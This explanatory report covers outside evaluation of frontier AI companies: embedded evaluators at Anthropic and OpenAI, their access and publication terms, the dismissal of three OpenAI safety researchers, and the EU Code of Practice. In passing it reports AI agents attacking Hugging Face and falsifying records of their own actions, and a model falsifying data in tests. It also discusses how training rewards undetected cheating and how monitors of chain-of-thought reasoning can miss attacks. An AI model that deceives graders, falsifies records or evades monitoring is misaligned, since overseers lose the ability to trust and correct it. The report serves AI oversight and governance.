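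An investigation of this kind starts only when a company discloses an incident or someone else catches it. Both happened here. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The company under investigation also decides whom to invite and what they may ask. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* at the online forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has to an accident, and wants legislation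 if companies won't grant it.

Outsiders sometimes catch incidents themselves. Hugging Face noticed the intruders, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) recounts how, after Anthropic's disclosure, a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents identified the software that Mythos 5 had uploaded. But victims and bystanders can notice only what reaches them, so they would not notice an agent quietly falsifying safety research inside a company.

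The objection is a good reason not to rely on invited investigations alone, but it doesn't make them less useful when they happen. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", which is a reason to learn as much as possible from it. If the law required companies to report serious incidents and fixed the conditions for an outside inquiry in advance, the company would no longer decide whether an inquiry starts. Such a law still would not uncover incidents that the company had failed to notice. To find those, outsiders need access before anyone reports harm, which METR has begun to receive under the arrangement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

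## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let **embedded evaluators** check how their companies handle safety. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for months, with access to its internal systems and staff. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also admit embedded evaluators.

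The promises covered access and publication. Altman offered "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

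Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives the fuller account of this access. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. They could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for problems it had missed. METR had much less access in its earlier work. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, it interviewed one employee, and during the Hugging Face investigation its team had to ask OpenAI for each dataset.

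"Employee-level" is still a loose standard, because employees of the same company see very different things. Someone in sales may know nothing about a training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a more precise test that METR proposed in October. Under that test, an evaluator would ideally have the code and infrastructure access that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code.

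### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether the models act as intended, and test their safeguards. Accenture says Faculty already tests models for some leading AI companies.

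Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture's press release refers more broadly to "AI safety", which could include a lot of other work, so the figure does not represent the cost of evaluating Anthropic.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. In this auditee-pays arrangement, the company being checked chooses and pays its checker, which gives the checker a motive to keep its client happy. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. In the meantime, it planned to try different arrangements, including pilots in which METR and other organisations would use their own money.

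Accenture and Anthropic also do business together. Anthropic (2025) announced in December 2025 that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, it could hurt sales at its parent company, Accenture. Accenture has a similar interest in OpenAI because it had announced a comparable partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

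Accenture's size gives it some protection from pressure. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over the five years. A small evaluator that got most of its income from one developer would have much more to lose. But the people running the Claude practice depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture as a whole does, and they may have influence over their colleagues at Faculty.

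### The argument over who approves the reports

Despite the promise of editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

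Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that it usually redacted confidential information.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, and METR (2026) already guards against them by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and limiting who can see the most sensitive material. It also disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A new training method might give a company a lead over its rivals and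 also cause its models to hide their intentions.

### METR inside Anthropic

By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible in its talks with some evaluators, and a week later it announced an agreement with METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

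Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Level | Access | Publication | Known evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
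| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluator can dispute redactions publicly | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

SecureBio is using its access to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. This lets Anthropic build trust before it shares secrets. But it also lets Anthropic see how an evaluator behaves before deciding whether it may publish freely, so an evaluator that wants more access or freedom has a reason to be agreeable.

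CNA reports that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News describes the same three categories as grounds for redaction, which is a weaker restriction because METR could still see the material and take it into account. The difference matters most for architecture, which affects how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and therefore how far to trust a monitor that reads its chain of thought.

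Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work better than the legal position, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report soon after the announcement. The first, on 20 October, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, on 5 November, covers the risks of automated research. METR had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without embedded staff, so the publication of these two doesn't show what the new access added. A separate METR report in November found that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. NPR reports that this finding raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its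 own. The report, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish, also led to calls for new regulation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the new agreements also cover training and internal use. OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the September White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

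| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak with |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the strength of its monitoring | The first phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
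| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, much longer than the three days it had to test GPT-6 Astra. If the team started on the day of the announcement, it would finish in mid-March 2027.

METR's first assessment concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can sample records of those attempts, as well as checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in the training run. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the run that the agreement covers. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed in October.

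The second METR assessment would test OpenAI's monitors, the systems that watch its agents for misbehaviour, but METR and OpenAI had only a preliminary agreement in November. METR had reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of the signals inside a model as it runs. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs and will publish some of what it learns. This may well make the models safer, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A company that helps debug a model's training is not in the best position to certify the model. Mowshowitz also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence,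 although a buyer could return with another offer.

### How Apollo's agreement works

Apollo has described its terms in more detail than the other evaluators. The terms show that an evaluator can work in a developer's office for months and still be unable to tell the public some of what it learns there.

The evaluator and the developer first agree on the questions. Apollo will assess four claims in two stages, using access that OpenAI chose to suit those claims. A fixed scope keeps the work manageable but can exclude the issues that turn out to matter most. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Apollo can at least list the questions it was unable to assess.

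Once the team is embedded, OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. Companies need to vet people who will handle their secrets, but this power would also let OpenAI turn away a well-qualified critic. It would help to know how often OpenAI rejects someone and why.

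Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If someone else approaches the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is a serious limit, because an employee with concerns might not want the company to know they had gone to an outsider.

Apollo also needs more than an employee's word before it can publish a claim. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's records and publish what it finds. Without evidence from the records, it needs an attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the lack of an attestation limits its conclusions.

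This rule keeps rumours out of the report and is better than a simple ban on using what employees say. But to ask for the attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and when only a few approved people could have known about the monitor, OpenAI may be able to guess who talked.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and whether misbehaviour would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. For example, if Apollo concluded that a set of practice tasks had taught a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI could ask it to remove the description of the tasks. Apollo could then tell readers that the missing description made the conclusion harder to check. These terms are better than those METR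 had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI could block some of METR's conclusions altogether.

Confidential findings won't always be easy to distinguish from embarrassing ones, since many will be both. The remedy Apollo has described for disputes over redactions is to explain publicly how a redaction affects its argument and let readers decide what to make of it. An independent referee who could read the redacted text would be more useful, because readers can't judge whether the redaction was justified.

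Evaluators also need rules about conflicts of interest. OpenAI said in September that assessors should disclose theirs. A stricter rule would impose a cooling-off period before evaluators could take a job at a company they had just examined. Without one, an evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to go easy on it. The ban on working at two companies at once, which Reuters reported was under discussion in October, would protect trade secrets but do little to stop evaluators from seeking favour with a future employer.

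Either rule would strain a field with only a few hundred specialists. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban on individuals working with both would force it to divide its staff between them, and a ban on organisations doing so would force it to choose one. The public would also lose out, because an evaluator that sees two companies can notice when one is careless by comparison.

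### What could confirm or refute Apollo's four claims

Apollo's claims concern subversion, a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. They are that training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo had already called for outsiders to assess training runs, and it has tested OpenAI's models for deception and sabotage several times.

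**Training did not incentivise subversion.** Apollo can check this claim by searching the training records for attempts in which the model broke a rule or deceived the system that graded it, and comparing their rewards with those for honest attempts. It can also test successive checkpoints to see whether the behaviour became more common.

Training can encourage cheating even when the grader catches most of it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model can't complete a task honestly. An honest failure scores 0, an undetected cheat scores 1, and the grader catches 95% of cheats and gives them 0. Cheating then scores 0.05 on average, which is more than an honest failure, so training encourages it. If the grader instead subtracts 0.1 for each cheat it catches, the average falls to 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.045, which is less than an honest failure. But undetected cheats still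 score 1, so the model may learn to cheat only in ways the grader misses.

Clear evidence that deception was rewarded more than honesty, and became more common as a result, would refute the claim. Confirming the claim is harder because Apollo would need a representative sample of the training records, and its access covers only "relevant" data and "selected" checkpoints. Apollo would also need to recognise the deceptive attempts that OpenAI's grader missed, because those are the ones that were rewarded.

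**Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.** Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. If "do not" means never, one well-documented case of subversion would refute this claim. The claim already looks false on that reading for GPT-6 Astra, which occasionally falsified data in Apollo's earlier tests. Apollo will need to say how often and how badly a model must misbehave for the claim to fail.

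Clean test results can only put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent runs, the usual 95% upper limit is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 300 cases over a million similar tasks inside the company. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful because Astra often writes that it may be in a test.

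Tests can also produce false alarms. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that many studies of AI scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Researchers sometimes remove every harmless option until the model does something shocking. They argue that this shows what the model is capable of, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show how the model will behave in ordinary work. Apollo could help by also running a version of each scenario in which the model has nothing to gain from deception. If the model misbehaves equally often in both versions, it may just be confused.

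A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo must first decide what counts as internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company test, and some falsified records of their own actions. If tests count, the claim is already false for the research model behind most of that attack.

Finding no attempts is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. For the first stage, OpenAI has offered Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. The flagged cases would not include attempts the monitors missed, so Apollo also needs a random sample of the unflagged records. A company can easily miss incidents in this kind of search, as Anthropic did in its own first one.

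**Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** Apollo could tell a model to secretly sabotage a task and see whether a monitor reading its chain of thought notices. It could repeat this with harder tasks, since a model may need to write down its plan for a hard task but not for an easy one. The claim would fail if the model often succeeded while its written reasoning looked innocent. If the monitor caught every attempt, that would be good evidence about a model following instructions to deceive, but weaker evidence about a model that had learned to deceive during training and did so without thinking about it in words.

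The third claim depends heavily on this one. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each of three attempts, the chance that it misses all three is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so a clean record would be convincing. But if all three attempts use the same trick and the monitor can't detect it, the monitor will miss them all. Its average catch rate is therefore less important than whether there is a type of attempt it consistently misses. METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in just three weeks.

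OpenAI wants these assessments to complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If all four claims held up, they would support a safety case about subversion, but they would not cover a model that openly does something reckless because it has misunderstood its task.

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Critics of the programme mostly compared it with what Altman had said in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She thinks interviews are important because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, whereas a real employee can talk to any colleague about work and see what other people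 are discussing.

Apollo can study a model's training records without reading Slack. Access to the messages would be far more useful for finding out whether a manager had ignored a warning, or whether staff believed that a safeguard worked. OpenAI's programme concentrates on the models and their safeguards, so it could produce excellent technical results and still reveal little about how the company makes decisions. Internal messages also contain a lot of private and irrelevant material, which is a good reason to control searches, but a company could do this without banning searches altogether.

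OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

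Standards are lacking, as Anthropic had also said in September, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised, especially since Anthropic had given METR broader access a month before. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners and acted voluntarily, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. His assessment seems right, since the agreements are better than anything OpenAI had allowed before, but none of them gives an assessor the access of an ordinary employee.

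### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A dispute in October increased concern about the limits on talking to staff. OpenAI had dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October. It said in a statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). Geo News adds that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

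The researchers gave a different account a week later. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He called the firings "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

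In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and protect open discussion of safety. They said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said that it agreed that monitoring is important and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the full statement.

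The public can't tell from this which account is right. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so the alleged mishandling of information remains unproven. Korbak's belief about the real motive is also unproven. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule and also be unpopular for raising concerns.

Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not clearly do so. It signed an agreement with METR six weeks after confirming the firings, though METR got less access than it had asked for. The effect on other employees is harder to measure. If they think that speaking to an evaluator could lose them their jobs, the evaluator will learn less from them even when the rules permit the conversation. Clear written rules would help staff, who would know what they may share, and the company,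 which could point to the rule if someone broke it.

### The open letter on independence

Outside researchers set out their own conditions before the companies finished negotiating. On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 of them, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward depends on its findings.

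By October, more than 200 scientists and researchers had signed. They also want broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. On 14 October, METR made related proposals, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

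The table compares the two programmes with the letter's conditions and adds METR's proposals on interviews and publication.

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ownership or control by a frontier developer | Appears met | Appears met | Appears met |
| No other significant business with developers | Not met | Appears met | Appears met for METR; doubtful for Goodfire; unclear for the others |
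| No payment that depends on findings | Anthropic pays; no known link to findings | Met; METR uses its own funding | Met for METR, which takes no money from AI companies; unclear for the others |
| Broad access | Promised, with details unsettled in September | Largely met, with three exclusions | Partly met; OpenAI selects the material |
| Protection from retaliation | Unclear | Partly met; Anthropic can't veto findings | Unclear |
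| Private interviews with staff (METR's proposal) | Direct conversations promised | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Restricted to approved contacts at Apollo and Transluce |
| Open and prompt publication (METR's proposal) | Unsettled; Anthropic reserves approval over new evaluators' reports | Largely met; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Partly met at Apollo, which can explain redactions |

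METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions, while Accenture's business with Anthropic clearly conflicts with one of them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out the same conflict. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by having Faculty report to people outside the Claude business, or by asking a nonprofit to check a sample of Faculty's work, but Accenture would still have an interest in selling Claude.

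David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. It announced in August that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, so it can afford to work without a fee. But friendships and shared beliefs can also bias an evaluator, and the letter's financial conditions don't address these. One safeguard is to use several evaluators with different backgrounds and compare their conclusions, as both companies say they intend to do.

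The condition on payment offers limited protection, because Anthropic could pay Accenture a fixed fee regardless of the findings and then choose not to renew the contract after a harsh report. An evaluator that funds its own work has a similar problem, because the company can end its access. METR can publish what it has already learned without Anthropic's permission, but it can't make Anthropic continue its access. Protection from retaliation would also have to cover the decision to end access, for example by fixing the length of access in advance and requiring the company to explain publicly why it ended an arrangement early.

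## External evaluation in the European Union's Code of Practice

Anthropic and OpenAI host embedded evaluators voluntarily, and either company can end the arrangement. The European Union has begun to regulate outside testing. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of the most advanced models, and a Code of Practice written to support the Act specifies when they must bring in independent evaluators.

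### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

The Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which can do many kinds of task and are advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Arab48 (2026), the developer must test the model (including for weaknesses and misuse), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattack. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

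The Act does not clearly oblige a developer to use external evaluators. Recital 114, part of its explanatory preamble, allows for internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. The firm requirement comes from the Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The first draft suggested that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, could itself test models before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Under the final text, the developer appoints the evaluators.

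The Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that do not sign must show compliance another way. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, nevertheless described testing by outside experts as an obligation of the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company that has not signed the Code could dispute that the Act requires such testing.

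OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, among others, have signed the Code. Only the safety and security chapter, one of three, concerns systemic risk. In July 2025, xAI agreed to sign that chapter alone, and Meta refused to sign the Code.

### From identifying a risk to reporting it

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's text. It requires each signatory to write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The signatory must also carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market:

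1. **Identification.** The company must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, and describe how each risk could lead to harm.
2. **Analysis.** It tests the model, works out the routes to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of each risk. It continues to monitor the model after release.
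3. **Acceptance.** It compares the model with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, and adds a safety margin for errors and later improvements in capability.
4. **Treatment.** If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.
5. **Reporting.** It sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the release. The report is due by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

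The first four steps follow the sequence of international risk management standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared those standards with five companies' frameworks and found that the frameworks often failed to explain why the company had chosen its thresholds, or how test results related to the likelihood and severity of harm. The Code improves on this by requiring companies to justify their thresholds and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. It also asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, for example to a board committee, and to provide enough staff and money for that oversight.

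The Code still lets each developer set its own risk tolerance. The tiers must describe what a model can do, but they don't have to state how much risk is acceptable, and the estimate of risk can be a word such as "moderate". SaferAI's framework calls for a tolerance stated as probability times severity, but a company can comply with the Code without one. Two signatories with equally dangerous models could set different limits and make opposite decisions about release while both following the Code. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but the Code gives it no common figure like the accident rate that regulators set for aircraft.

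Serious incidents have separate deadlines. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring can meet the deadline even if it reports long after the incident. OpenAI, for example, took at least a week after the Hugging Face attack to discover that its model was involved.

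### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

As part of the full assessment, independent external evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The Code sets out what they should receive:

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes its internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** Evaluators should get relevant details of the training data and earlier test results.
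- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. SecureBio had four to test GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities.
- **Resources.** The company must provide enough computing power and engineering support for the tests.

This is grey-box access, and it could approach white-box access for some tests. The phrase "as appropriate" gives the company some discretion to offer less.

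A qualified evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. To count as independent, it must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition does not expressly ban fees, so an evaluator with many clients could probably accept them, but one that gets most of its income from a single developer would have trouble qualifying as independent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors.

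A company can skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and still failed to appoint one. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. The company must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception has three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of both general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

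After a model's release, the Code also requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with few safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, such as protecting user data. It also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk. Evaluators would have more freedom under these terms than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI could permanently block some conclusions.

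The Code requires each signatory to assess, at least once a year, whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. It does not require an outside compliance review, and it calls for outside assurance of a signatory's risk management only "as appropriate". A signatory could therefore have excellent independent tests of its model while no outsider except the AI Office checks whether it kept its other commitments.

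### Two hypothetical releases

Suppose a signatory has already released Model A after a full assessment. It now plans to release Model B, which is more capable, and Model C, a smaller and cheaper version of A.

Model B scores 80% on a test of general ability, compared with 65% for Model A, but they score the same in biology. The company can't use the first exception even for biological risk, because B's general score is much higher. It needs outside evaluators for all four listed risks.

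The company keeps a public call for evaluators open for 20 business days. It finds qualified evaluators for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation. Their tests take another 20 business days, so the search and the tests last eight weeks in total. For manipulation, the company can rely on its own tests if it widens its safety margin to allow for the extra uncertainty and explains the failed search in its Model Report. The Code does not specify how much wider the margin should be.

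The cyber evaluators find that B breaks into a well-defended corporate network in three out of ten attempts. The company had set its risk tier at five out of ten. It must consider whether more attempts or better tools would bring B to that level. It could still release B against the evaluators' advice, as long as it justifies the decision and tells the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' work influenced it. The AI Office might not see the report until release day, when customers already have access to the model.

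Model C scores lower than A on every test, so it probably needs no outside evaluation. This no longer holds if C is so cheap to run that criminals could run thousands of copies at once, because that might be a materially different way to cause harm. The company decides whether it is materially different and must justify that decision in its report.

These rules are harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market. The requirement for a full assessment applies mainly to releases, so it would probably not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

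### Objections from both sides

*AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that developers have objected to the cost of the required evaluations and the risk to their intellectual property. In the example above, the company would have to begin its search at least eight weeks before release, and a delay can be expensive when competitors are about to release their own models. Giving outsiders a version without safeguards creates another opportunity for theft or misuse.

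The Code reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. A company can begin its search for evaluators while training the model, and it doesn't have to repeat earlier assessments that still apply. It must protect the model during testing, and evaluators must have their own security procedures. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and those companies can generally manage several weeks of testing. But the experts also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold so that the rules would still apply only to the most advanced models.

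Critics, by contrast, worry that the rules leave too much to the companies. In November 2026, the nonprofits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The two exceptions can be criticized because a company decides for itself whether a model is similarly safe to a reference model, which may never have had an outside evaluation. Any model released before the Code's publication can serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A later model that had no outside evaluation because the company found no evaluator can also serve as a reference, so one missed evaluation could exempt several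 later models from outside evaluation.

The first exception is still narrower than it looks, because it does not cover any model clearly more capable than its reference. The second could matter more for new frontier models, because a company may search in good faith and still fail to find a qualified evaluator who is free. The field has only a few hundred specialists, and many of them already work with several developers. Training more evaluators would help more than tightening the wording.

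### The part nonprofits played

The European Commission appointed independent experts, some of them from nonprofits, to lead the drafting. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) names nine chairs and vice-chairs for the safety and security chapter. They include Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Daniel Privitera of the Berlin nonprofit KIRA Center, and Marta Ziosi of Oxford University, the lead author of the comparison with international standards. They served as individuals, so their employers did not necessarily endorse the text.

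Other organisations could comment through a plenary and its working groups. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) is organised around the Code's requirements and is in the public domain, so any company can copy it. An earlier version followed the Code's third draft.

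Staff from SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab helped write the comparison with international standards, which ends with recommendations for people writing future standards. It doesn't show that any standards committee adopted them. Nonprofits also formally advise the EU on how to apply the Act. In November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as co-chair for non-commercial views, alongside a co-chair from an AI company.

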